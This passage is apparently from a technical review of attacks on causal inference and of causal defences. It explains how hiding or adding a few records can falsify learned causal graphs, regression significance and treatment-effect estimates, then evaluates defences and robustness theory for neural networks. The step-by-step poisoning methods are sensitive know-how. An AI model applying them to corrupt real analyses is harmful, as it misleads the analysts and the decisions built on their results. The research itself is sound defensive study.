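Suppose 40% of people have high income and high savings, 40% have low income and low savings, and 10% fall into each mixed group. The supplier wants income and savings to look independent, with 25% of people in each group. The ratio of the target share to the true share is 25/40 = 0.625 for the matching groups and 25/10 = 2.5 for the mixed ones. The supplier therefore shows all the mixed records but only 0.625/2.5, or a quarter, of the matching ones. The visible records in each group then equal 10% of the original data and 25% of what the analyst can see, so income and savings appear uncorrelated.

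This removes both values for 60% of the people. In general, the share left visible is one divided by the largest ratio, so hiding a stronger link requires removing more data. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that the false model fits at least as well as any other if the data is unlimited and the analyst assumes values are missing at random. To delete an arrow, the supplier needs to blank only the variable it points to and that variable's direct causes.

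The second method, LAMM, is a heuristic for finite datasets, designed to hide fewer values. A neural network takes each record and assigns a probability to every possible pattern of blanks. The attacker simulates the model that the analyst would fit to the incomplete data, measures its distance from the false model, adds a penalty for blanks, and adjusts the network to reduce the total. Training uses several starting points because the attacker doesn't know where the analyst's algorithm will start.

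The table gives results against MissDAG, a method that learns graphs from incomplete data and uses NOTEARS as one of its steps. The ranges cover five ways of starting the algorithm. For comparison, the last column gives results when the same number of values are hidden at random.

| Data | Method | Share of all cells hidden | Arrow removed by the attack | Arrow removed by random blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
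| Simulated, 3 variables | LAMM | 27% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulated, 6 variables | Rejection sampling | about 23% | 100% | 0–100% |
| Sachs protein data, 11 variables | LAMM | 13.9% | 70–95% | 15–50% |

The first row shows the clearest success. LAMM also defeated two versions of the PC algorithm there, although it was designed against a different kind of method.

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks. The attack blanked 70% of the rows in the two columns it targeted, which often removed the link even when the rows weren't carefully chosen. The attack also tried to reduce the link's strength only from 0.4 to 0.25, just below the 0.3 cut-off that NOTEARS uses to discard links. The versions of PC have no such cut-off and nearly always kept the link.

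The overall share of blanks in the protein data is low, but they are concentrated in three columns, where they make up 51% of the cells. The arrow came from a graph that NOTEARS had learned from the complete data, and that graph already differed from the accepted one in 12 places. So LAMM can change the algorithm's output on real data, but that output already contained errors before the attack.

### Do the usual repairs for missing data help?

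Many analysts deal with missing values before they fit a model, for example by dropping incomplete rows, filling each gap with the column's average, or predicting it from the other columns. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, built attacks on all three methods. The attacks targeted a regression coefficient rather than a graph, and aimed to make an important feature look statistically insignificant.

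In an example with two features, hiding one feature's value in 8.4% of the data points made that feature look irrelevant (p = 0.688). The model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so an auditor who checked its predictions would have seen little wrong.

On four real datasets, the attack worked whenever it was designed for the method the analyst used to handle missing values. It usually hid 4.5% to 18.1% of one column, but it hid 40.2% in a housing dataset when the analyst dropped incomplete rows. Hiding the same number of values at random never worked, so the loss of data doesn't explain the result.

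An attacker who guesses wrong about how missing data will be repaired has less success. Attacks designed for average-filling often failed against the other methods, while those designed for row-dropping carried over more widely. MICE, which repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others, was the most resistant repair. It protected the feature in the housing and wine data but failed on the German credit and diabetes data.

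### Moving a treatment effect

The same method can change an estimated causal effect. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2026), Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues used records of 11,400 pairs of low-weight twins. Being the heavier twin lowers mortality by 1.61 percentage points. The attacker wanted the analyst to conclude that it raises mortality by 10 points, and could hide only data on the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain.

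An attacker can hide the pregnancy length of heavier twins who were born very early and died. If the analyst fills the blanks with the average length, these pregnancies look ordinary, and the model attributes the deaths to weight. The table gives the range across four estimators for this method of filling blanks.

| Share of records the attacker controls | Share of the two columns hidden | Estimated effect, percentage points |
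|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2% | 7.7 to 10.5 |
| 75% | 11.1% | 3.3 to 10.1 |
| 50% | 24.3% | 3.0 to 7.3 |
| 25% | 12.5% | −1.5 to 2.3 |

With full control, the attacker hid about 820 values in a training set of some 5,700 records. The benchmark gives the attacker an unnecessary advantage, though. It picks one twin from each pair at random. If that choice ignored the babies' other characteristics, simply comparing death rates between heavier and lighter twins would give roughly the right answer, and the attack couldn't affect it. Most observational studies can't rely on such a simple comparison.

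An attacker who can add records needs even fewer. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* examines a common estimator, augmented inverse-probability weighting, which predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, then corrects the predictions with the observed outcomes. The correction gives more weight to people who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got, because each of them stands in for many similar people who didn't get it.

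Suppose a study of 1,566 people estimates how much weight smokers gain after quitting, and an attacker adds a record of one more quitter. The recorded features imply a 5% chance of quitting, and the recorded weight gain is 10 kg below the prediction. Dividing the −10 kg difference by 0.05 gives a correction of −200 kg. Averaged over 1,567 people, this one record lowers the estimate by about 0.13 kg, if the prediction models don't change.

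A real study with about 1,600 records estimated a gain of 3.40 kg. Adding 16 plausible records, 1% of the total, and refitting the models could lower the estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg. Adding 5% lowered it to about 0.04 kg. Each added record combined a real participant's features with an outcome whose error stayed within the 1st and 99th percentiles of the usual errors.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model of treatment or the model of outcomes is correct, but this does not protect it from adversarial records. In simulations with both models correct and a true effect of 0.5, adding 1% adversarial records moved the estimate by 0.11 when treated and untreated people were similar, and by 1.76 when they were very different. Random plausible records had almost no effect, so a test with ordinary noise would not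 have revealed the problem.

Similar attacks work on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different decision rule would have done. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) reports that five popular methods were highly vulnerable when tested on medical and control data.

### Which defences work?

Limiting the statistical weight given to any one person is the best-supported defence for effect estimates. In simulations with very different groups, *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* found that capping the weights at 3 cut the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.23 without increasing the error on clean data. In the smoking study, a cap of 5 helped much less, and 16 records could still move the estimate by 1.12 to 1.21 kg. Caps can also bias the estimate when the outcome model is wrong. The method's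 guaranteed limit on the damage was at least ten thousand times larger than the typical damage, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

Limiting how many records each source can add protects less than tests with fixed prediction models suggest. In a simulated network of eight sites, the defender accepted at most one new record per contributor, four per site and 32 overall. These limits reduced the largest possible shift by 60% when the prediction models were held fixed, but by only 8.8% when the models were refitted. They did spread the attack more evenly across sites, with the most heavily used site typically supplying 12.5% of the poisoned records, down from 36.9%.

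For the PC algorithm, a 2019 defence relearns the graph with each new batch of data and sets the batch aside if the graph changes. An attacker can get around this by spreading the poison over several batches, and the batch that changes the graph may contain no poisoned records at all. A second check therefore flags records whose combination of values is less likely under the trusted model than it would be if the variables were unrelated. Together the two checks caught the attacks in the tests, but they need a clean dataset to start from, and the second can flag many unpoisoned records. In the Chest Clinic network, for example, if it considered only smoking and bronchitis, it would flag every smoker without bronchitis, which is a fifth of all patients.

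Defences against hidden values are the least developed. Koyuncu and colleagues tried two existing methods that use a clean validation set to score each record's usefulness, then discard the lowest-scoring records. One restored the feature's significance in the housing data after discarding 30% of the records. The other failed on the wine data even after discarding 50%.

They expect methods that model why values are missing to do better, but didn't test any. Such methods have to assume something about the pattern of missing values, because you can't infer it from the visible data alone, and an attacker can choose a pattern that violates the assumption.

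Besides signing single values, each source could sign a list of the fields it had measured, so the analyst would know which blanks were added later. Comparing the share of missing values across suppliers would also help. In the twin experiment, the attacker with a quarter of the records had to hide about half of those records' values in the two columns, while everyone else's were complete, so an analyst who looked only at the total would have seen 12.5% missing in those columns.

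Experiments offer a different kind of check. If a bank raises the incomes of randomly chosen customers and their savings rise, changing the units in the data cannot make savings look like the cause. But none of these attacks seems to have been tried against a system that combines observational and experimental data. An attacker who handles the experiment's records can also hide or alter those records. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* cites earlier work in which the attacker chose who received the treatment in a randomised trial.

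## How much protection does a causal predictor give, and at what cost?

A bank that knows what causes savings can base its estimates on those causes alone and ignore net worth, which a forger can inflate. In a linear model, this causal predictor has a strong guarantee. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, describe its coefficients as the solution to

minimise over b: the maximum over interventions of the average of (Y − bX)²

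Here Y is the target, X stands for the other observed variables, and the interventions can change any of them by any amount.

Only the causal coefficients keep the worst-case error finite. Suppose the bank gives net worth a weight of w. An attacker who adds s to net worth without changing savings moves the estimate by ws. The squared error then grows with w²s², which has no limit unless w is zero. A wrong weight on income also makes the worst-case error unbounded. If an extra dollar of income adds one dollar to savings but the bank assumes $1.50, an attacker can make the error as large as they like by changing incomes enough.

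The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't change the mechanism that produces the target. The linear result allows hidden confounders, provided the attacker doesn't change them either. But with hidden confounders, ordinary regression doesn't find the causal coefficients, as in the earlier model with family wealth.

*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) extends the result to nonlinear predictors and to losses other than squared error. This version assumes independent noise terms, which rules out hidden confounders. It also requires the attacker to keep the causes within the range of the training data. Visentin and Cheridito say that an earlier theorem for squared error needed this condition but left it out. In the proof, the attacker replaces every variable that isn't a direct cause of the target with random values unrelated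 to the target. A predictor then gains nothing from using those variables, so it can't beat the best function of the causes.

### The break-even point

In the model with inheritance and net worth, where all coefficients and noise variances are 1, the ordinary predictor is ½ income + ½ net worth − ½ inheritance. The table compares its mean squared error with that of the causal predictor, which uses income alone.

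| What the attacker raises by s | Ordinary predictor | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Net worth | 0.5 + 0.25s² | 1 |
| Income or inheritance, with their effects | 0.5 | 1 |
| Savings, with their effects | 0.5 + 0.25s² | 1 + s² |
| Income on the application form only | 0.5 + 0.25s² | 1 + s² |

Against an attack on net worth, the causal predictor has a lower average error than the ordinary predictor only if s exceeds √2, or about $1,410. That is 0.7 standard deviations of net worth, so the attack doesn't have to be extreme. But this assumes that the attacker changes every customer's record. If only one customer in ten inflates their net worth, the ordinary predictor's average error is 0.5 + 0.025s², and the threshold rises to about $4,470.

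In the last two rows, the causal predictor does worse at every value of s. Money paid straight into savings changes the target's mechanism, which the guarantee excludes. The false application form is a more practical problem, and the guarantee doesn't cover it either, because the stated income is an effect of actual income, not a cause of savings. By relying on income alone, the bank protects itself from customers who inflate their net worth but becomes more vulnerable to those who lie about their income.

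The bank can also choose something in between. If it expects shifts in net worth of up to s, the weights with the lowest worst-case error are the ordinary ones, calculated as if the noise in net worth had variance 1 + s². For s = √2, this gives

¾ income + ¼ net worth − ¼ inheritance

This predictor's error is 0.625 without an attack and 0.75 at the break-even point, where the other two have an error of 1. Its error stays below the causal predictor's until the shift exceeds 2.45.

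### Anchor regression

Anchor regression finds this kind of compromise without a known graph. It uses an anchor, a variable that affects others in the system but that none of them affects, such as the region or time period in which the data arose. The method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues splits each prediction error into a part that a linear function of the anchor can explain and a part that it can't:

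minimise over b: average (unexplained part)² + γ · average (explained part)²

Raising γ penalises predictors whose errors differ from one region to another. Three values of γ correspond to familiar methods:

- γ = 0 removes the differences between regions before fitting the line.
- γ = 1 is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which uses only the variation that comes from the anchor. This gives the causal coefficients if the anchor moves the predictors in enough directions, affects the target only through them and has no link to the hidden confounders.

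Suppose the bank has data from two equally large regions, with A = 1 in the richer one and A = −1 in the poorer one. Family wealth W is a hidden confounder:

income = A + W + U1
savings = income + W + U2

This example comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, but with household names for the variables and a weaker confounder. The last four columns of the table give the mean squared error in a new region where A takes the value shown.

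| Method | Slope | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2.24 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 5.50 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 3.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.14 | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| γ → ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The main theorem shows that γ sets the maximum attack strength the objective accounts for. For a linear SCM and any b, the objective equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts that act in the same directions as the anchor and are at most √γ times as strong as its typical effect in the training data. With γ = 5, the bank minimises its worst error over incomes shifted by up to √5, or 2.24, and that error is 1.86.

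If the anchor also affects the target or the hidden confounder directly, the large-γ limit no longer gives the causal coefficients, but the theorem still holds and covers shifts in those variables too. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) presents anchor regression as sensible when the assumptions behind instrumental variables fail.

The causal predictor has no such protection against a change in the confounder. If family wealth rises by t everywhere, the causal predictor's error in the example becomes 2 + t², while the predictor with a slope of 1.5 has an error of only 1.5 + 0.25t². A predictor with a slope of 2 would have an error of 2 however much wealth changed. The most robust predictor therefore depends on which variable the attacker can change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also report an example in which the causal coefficient did worse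 than all three alternatives at every size of shift.

Sometimes the bank has only a noisy measurement of the anchor. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) show in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* that the noise shrinks the set of shifts the method covers. If half the variance of the measurement is noise, setting γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to 1.73 instead of 2.24. With one measurement, the bank generally can't tell how much of the variance is noise, so it can't know how much protection it has. Two measurements with independent errors restore the full guarantee, as long as each reflects every way the anchor can vary.

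### Attacks in directions the data never showed

Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions that appear in the training data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies shifts in other directions, using linear models with hidden confounding in which the target's mechanism stays the same. Training data from several environments identify the causal coefficients only along the directions in which those environments differ. Many models with different coefficients in other directions fit the data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case error.

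They therefore choose the predictor with the lowest error under the worst shift and the worst model that fits the data. This needs some limit on the unknown coefficients, so they assume that the whole coefficient vector has a length of at most C. The error to minimise is then the sum of three terms:

1. the error on unshifted data;
2. a penalty for departing from the known causal coefficients, which grows with the strength of familiar shifts;
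3. γ′ (C′ + size of b in the new directions)², where √γ′ is the largest possible shift in a new direction and C′ is the largest possible size of the unknown coefficients.

For example, suppose the bank has data from only one region, where income = W + U1 and savings = income + W + U2. It has never seen incomes shift, and it assumes only that the effect of a dollar of income on savings lies between −2 and 2. The worst-case error for a slope of b is

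6 − 6b + 2b² + γ′(2 + |b|)²

If incomes may shift by up to 1.22, then γ′ = 1.5. The least-squares slope of 1.5 has a worst-case error of 19.9. The best slope is 0, with an error of 12, so the bank should ignore income. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that when shifts in new directions are large enough, the optimal predictor ignores those directions. For smaller shifts, it uses them partly.

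Ignoring income gives this protection but raises the error on unshifted data from 1.5 to 6. With a little causal knowledge, the bank could protect itself with a much smaller increase in error. If it knew that extra income never reduces savings, it would only have to consider effects between 0 and 2. The best slope would then be 1, with a worst-case error of 3.5. The theorem's limit is the same for positive and negative effects, so it can't represent this kind of knowledge.

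Kostin and colleagues also tested the methods on single-cell data from experiments that had switched off individual genes. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells in which one of those three genes was off. When the test data contained only the same intervention, anchor regression and a related method performed best. Once they also included interventions on the other two genes, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new method's error stayed relatively stable, and its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar interventions. The proof that the new method is optimal covers only linear models, so this result on real cells is encouraging.

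The test shows that it is risky for a defender to choose a robust method by how well it handles past attacks, because a method tuned to those attacks can be worse than no defence against a different attack.

### The same trade-off in other settings

Visentin and Cheridito compared a causal and an ordinary predictor on a randomly generated linear model with ten variables, two of which were targets. They replaced the mechanisms of other variables at random and measured the strength of each intervention by how much it changed the variable's values. The ordinary predictor did better under weak interventions because it could use variables that the causal predictor ignored. As interventions grew stronger, the ordinary predictor's error increased first in the worst cases, where it rose rapidly, while the causal predictor's worst-case error stayed stable. They conclude that non-causal methods can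 remain close to optimal when only mild shifts are likely. That conclusion is less reassuring for security than for ordinary changes in the data, because an attacker looks for the worst case.

They also show that a causal predictor can depend on very small differences in its inputs. Suppose a cause equals either ε or −ε, and the target is its sign. The target is perfectly predictable for any positive ε, however small, but at ε = 0 the best possible mean squared error is 1. Two datasets can therefore be almost identical by the usual measures of distance and still differ completely in how useful the cause is for predicting the target. In their experiments, causal predictors trained on synthetic data had much larger worst-case errors if the program that generated the data did not use the causal graph.

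*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* reports a similar trade-off for methods that translate a detailed causal model into a simpler one. A good translation gives the same answer whether the analyst intervenes before or after simplifying. In tests on linear models, the non-robust method was slightly more accurate when the test data contained few corrupted records, and the robust method was more accurate when they contained many. On a nonlinear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the robust method was more accurate even without corruption, apparently because the non-robust method had overfitted.

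The table gives the average translation error on fully corrupted data from battery manufacturing and from coloured images of digits.

| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same method without robustness | 320 ± 148 | 22,201 ± 1,493 |
| Best other method | 357 ± 145 | 471 ± 9 |
| Robust, limit set by theory | 297 ± 168 | 215 ± 9 |
| Robust, best limit in the test | 268 ± 142 | 48 ± 1 |

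The improvement on the battery data is small compared with the variation between runs. It is much clearer on the digits, but the last row overstates it because a defender wouldn't know the best limit in advance. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* also assumes known graphs without hidden confounders.

### Training on interventions

A defender who can run experiments can also include their results in the training data. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tests this on a synthetic dataset of points arranged like a windmill. A variable A determines which blade a point is on, and a second variable B, which is caused by A, determines its distance from the centre. In the ordinary data, B always equals A. The classifier has to predict A, but B is easier to detect, so the classifier learns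 to rely on B.

A standard network was trained on 40,000 points, 1% of them from interventions that set B at random. It predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% when B was random. Giving the interventional points equal weight in training raised accuracy under random B to 68.65%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary data to 93.24% because the network relied less on B.

Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, uses one more fact about interventions. When the experimenter sets B at random, it is independent of A, so the network's internal representations of the two should be independent as well. RepLIn penalises any dependence between them, but only on the interventional points. In a second set of tests, it was combined with the equal weighting:

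| Share of interventional training data | Standard training | Best competing method | RepLIn with equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 88.5% |

The figures are accuracies in predicting A when B is random. Most of RepLIn's gain comes with the first few per cent of interventional data, so a defender may not need many experiments. The theoretical guarantee requires far more interventional data. In a linear model with all coefficients and variances equal to 1, it applies only if at least a third of the training data is interventional. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. To use the method, the defender must also know which variable the experimenter changed and what its causes are.

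### Does robustness require a causal model?

All the predictors discussed so far apply one fixed rule whatever the attacker does. A more ambitious approach is to adapt to each change. For example, if the bank learned that every net worth figure had risen by s, it could subtract s and bring its error back to 0.5, while the causal predictor's error would stay at 1.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how far the agent's average payoff falls below the best possible under the same change. If regret is zero for every change in the range, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or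 indirectly affect the payoff. If regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a bank must decide whether to lend without seeing the application, and it gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 1 if the borrower defaults. We want to know θ, the chance that someone repays if an intervention gives them a job.

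1. Tell the bank that, with probability p, the borrower will get a job, and that otherwise something will force them to default. The chance of repayment is pθ.
2. Raise p until the bank starts to lend. An optimal bank does so when pθ reaches ½.
3. If the switch comes at p = 0.625, then θ = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

Repeating this with an intervention that takes the job away shows whether employment affects repayment at all. If the bank's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the estimate of θ can be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

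The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. This covers prediction but excludes, for instance, a robot that moves objects.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable according to its own value alone, and under every random mixture of such interventions. These must cover all the environment variables, including ones the agent can't observe.
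- The environment variables include all common causes, and the observer knows the payoff function.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The agent in the theorem also knows which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this only strengthens the result, because adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard.

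The third assumption is by far the most demanding, and no real system has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect agents that withstand fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish which part. "Learned" here means that someone could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions under all the interventions, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robust network stores anything resembling a graph.

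The causal predictor needs only the target's direct causes and their coefficients. It limits the worst error, but it doesn't have low regret, which would mean coming close to the best possible result under each change and takes much more knowledge. With no attack, for example, the causal predictor's error is 0.5 higher than necessary.

The theorem also implies that limits on causal discovery limit defence. If we can't tell from the training data whether a label causes a feature or the feature causes the label, no training method can guarantee low regret under interventions on both. Unlabelled data from the changed environment may help, because if the label is the cause, intervening on it also changes the distribution of the feature.

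Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as industrial robots. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a parallel result for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals in one unchanging environment. These agents must have learned how their actions change the state of the world, but that knowledge can leave the causal links between parts of the state undetermined. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which change has occurred. They have to infer it from experience, so whatever they know about the current environment must be in their memory.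 This is closer to a defender's position, since attackers rarely reveal what they have changed.

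## Do causal defences protect neural networks in practice?

Causal defences for neural networks rest on the claim that ordinary adversarial examples, such as a photograph with a tiny change, fool a network because it relies on patterns that accompany the label without causing it. If so, a network that used only causal features would resist bounded perturbations without being trained on them.

### The confounding account

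Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, illustrate the claim with handwritten digits. Images of a 1 contain many vertical edges, so a classifier can do well by counting them, and an attacker can fool it by tampering with a few faint edges. They treat such patterns as a confounder C that affects both the image X and the label Y. P(Y | X), which a network learns, then mixes the effect of the image with the influence of C, while P(Y | do(X)) contains only the effect of the image. An attacker who wants the wrong label ŷ solves

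maximise over δ: P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ))

subject to P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x))

The constraint requires the perturbation to preserve the image's real content and also makes the second term of the objective constant. The solution is therefore the same as for an ordinary targeted attack. The formula redescribes the attack and can't confirm the theory, because it classes every error that a small perturbation can cause as confounding, whatever its origin.

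The formula also makes sense only if the image causes the label, so Y must be the label that a person assigns after looking at the image. If the label causes the image, as when a digit determines what a person writes, intervening on the image gives no information about the label, just as fixing everyone's savings gave the bank no information about their incomes. P(Y | do(X = x)) would then be the same for every image and couldn't be used to classify them.

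Tang and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with 12,000 generated images of triangles, squares and circles, each containing small coloured blocks. Each block had an 80% chance of being blue in a triangle image, green in a square image or red in a circle image, and a 10% chance of being each of the other two colours. Colour therefore predicted the shape without being part of it. When they attacked an ordinary network, the perturbations mostly changed the blocks' colours and barely altered the shapes, whereas attacks on their defended network, CiiV, altered the shapes.

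The experiment shows that a network can learn a planted correlation and that an attack will then exploit it. But the attack had a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, so that it would always succeed and its changes would be visible. The experiment doesn't show whether invisible changes to natural photographs work in the same way.

### Other explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that many small changes add up in a nearly linear model, requires no confounder. Suppose a label is either 1 or −1, and each of 3,072 features equals 0.05 times the label plus independent noise with variance 1. The label is the only common cause of the features. A classifier that has learned the true P(Y | X) adds up the features and is right 99.7% of the time, the best possible accuracy. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.1 towards the wrong label, a tenth of the noise's standard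 deviation, reduces the accuracy to 0.3%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another explanation. A network in superposition represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a change along one also affects others. Other researchers blame the geometry of high-dimensional data, or training sets that are too small to determine a robust boundary.

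*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that a network trained on incorrectly labelled images can still classify ordinary test images well. The training images carried adversarial perturbations towards their incorrect labels, so those perturbations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class. This counts against the view that perturbations are meaningless noise, but it doesn't show whether the patterns reflect a confounder or are weak effects of the label, like the 3,072 features above.

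Experiments that change one factor at a time could distinguish between these accounts. If confounding is responsible, attacks with a small budget should mostly fail when we colour the blocks in the shapes dataset at random. If superposition is responsible, vulnerability should change with the number of features packed into each internal dimension, even when the data stay the same. If small effects add up, adding weak features should make a network more vulnerable even when nothing confounds them. More than one account may be right, since a real network could have all these weaknesses.

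### Masks as an instrument

CiiV tries to remove the confounding without observing the confounder. It uses an instrumental variable, which affects the image, is independent of the confounder and affects the label only through the image. The instrument is a randomly drawn mask, loosely modelled on the retina, that keeps most of the pixels near a chosen centre and fewer of those further away. Tang and colleagues assume that the response to a causal feature grows in proportion to the share of the image left visible, while the response to a fragile local pattern doesn't. For a causal feature, a mask that shows 40% of the image should therefore produce twice the response of one that shows 20%. Training penalises departures from this proportion.

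In the CiiV paper's tests on CIFAR-10, CiiV alone had a robust accuracy of 43.2% under AutoAttack with the usual l∞ budget, the same as adversarial training. Combining the two gave 54.2%. On mini-ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, CiiV alone reached 8.7%, compared with 13.5% for adversarial training and 19.3% for the combination.

These figures may be too high because the defence is random. An attacker who computes a gradient from one draw of the mask may find a perturbation that fails on the next draw. A suitable test would use an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind and, for a random defence, averages gradients over many draws. Tang and colleagues ran several useful checks, finding that accuracy fell to zero when PGD could make unlimited changes and that gradient-free attacks did less damage than gradient-based ones. But they don't report an attack that averages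 over the masks.

One of their own comparisons makes the omission more worrying. CiiV also averages several copies of the image, each with random changes in brightness, and averaging more copies makes the result less random.

| Copies averaged | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 (default) | 86.9% | 43.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 37.9% |

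Tang and colleagues reason that fewer copies suppress more of the confounding patterns. The table fits equally well with the explanation that randomness hinders the attack and the apparent protection disappears when the randomness does. An attack that averages gradients would show which explanation is right.

### Modelling what an attacker can change

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, reverse the causal arrow so that it runs from the label to the image. In their system, deep CAMA, an image has three causes: the label Y, factors M that someone could manipulate, such as the position of a digit, and all remaining factors Z, such as handwriting style. A valid attack is an intervention on M that changes neither the label nor the mechanism that produces the image from the three causes.

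Deep CAMA learns to generate images from Y, Z and M, then classifies a new image by asking which label could most plausibly have produced it. It treats clean training images as having M = 0. When it meets manipulated images, it adapts:

1. Collect a batch of the new images, without labels.
2. Update only the parts of the network that represent M and its effects, so that the model can generate these images too.
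3. Classify the images with the updated model.

This resembles the bank that works out how much every net worth figure has risen and subtracts that amount. The method relies on a batch of inputs because a single high net worth could mean high savings or a false statement, whereas a shift in the whole distribution is evidence of manipulation. It can therefore learn little from an attack that alters only one input.

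The tests on shifted digits suit this design well. An ordinary network trained on horizontally shifted digits became worse at recognising vertically shifted ones, but deep CAMA did not. Deep CAMA could adapt to a new shift using as little as 1% of the shifted test images. It also did much better than an ordinary network on a synthetic dataset with a known graph, when the team shifted the target's co-parents and let the changes affect the variables that depend on them. It kept this advantage when the team gave it a graph that mislabelled a few children as co-parents, but the advantage shrank as the number of errors grew.

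The evidence about adversarial examples is much weaker. On digits, adapting raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by a further 20 to 40 percentage points. However, Zhang and colleagues adapted to the entire attacked test set and scored the same attacked images before and after adaptation, so the attacker had no chance to respond to the update. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the design excludes gradient-based attacks, because these perturbations depend on the label and the victim network, while their M does not.

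Natural images were also a problem for the generative model. Classifiers of this type got fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images right, so the team tested Deep CAMA only on telling aeroplanes from frogs. Without an attack, it classified 88.9% of these images correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network. Adaptation raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points in most of the attack tests but failed against PGD with a large budget.

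*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements a similar idea with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The model separates the factors S that determine the label from the other factors Z, and training penalises any information the two share. To classify an image, the system first purifies it (alters it to remove a possible perturbation), then infers S and predicts the label from S alone.

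On 2,000 synthetic cases that followed the assumed graph, a causal model with the separation kept at least 71.8% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 61.4% for one without it. An ordinary classifier had already dropped to zero at a fifth of that attack's budget. On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff averaged 86.4% accuracy over several attacks it hadn't trained on, 4 points more than the best earlier defence in the comparison.

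That doesn't make it better than the leaderboard models at about 75%, because an average over attacks is an easier test than AutoAttack's worst case. Purification also adds a long computation between the image and the answer, which can cause an attack to fail even though it would succeed if it optimised through every step. The most useful measure for a system like this is its worst-case accuracy under attacks on the whole procedure.

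### Adding a causal term to adversarial training

CausalAdv starts from a graph in which content and style both cause the image, but only content causes the label. Content and style are independent until we see the image, when they become dependent, like the coin tosses in Pearl's example. A network can therefore use style to predict the label, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker succeeds by changing the relation between style and label.

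They add a second classifier, which predicts the label from the part of the network's internal representation that its main classifier doesn't use. This part stands for style. Training then minimises

loss on attacked images + γ · loss on clean images + λ · (style loss on attacked images + β · style loss on clean images)

Setting γ and λ to zero leaves only the first term, which is standard adversarial training. If the first term uses the network's own predictions as targets instead of the true labels, setting λ to zero gives TRADES, an established variant that trades off clean accuracy against robustness. This makes it easy to isolate the causal contribution, which is whatever the style terms add.

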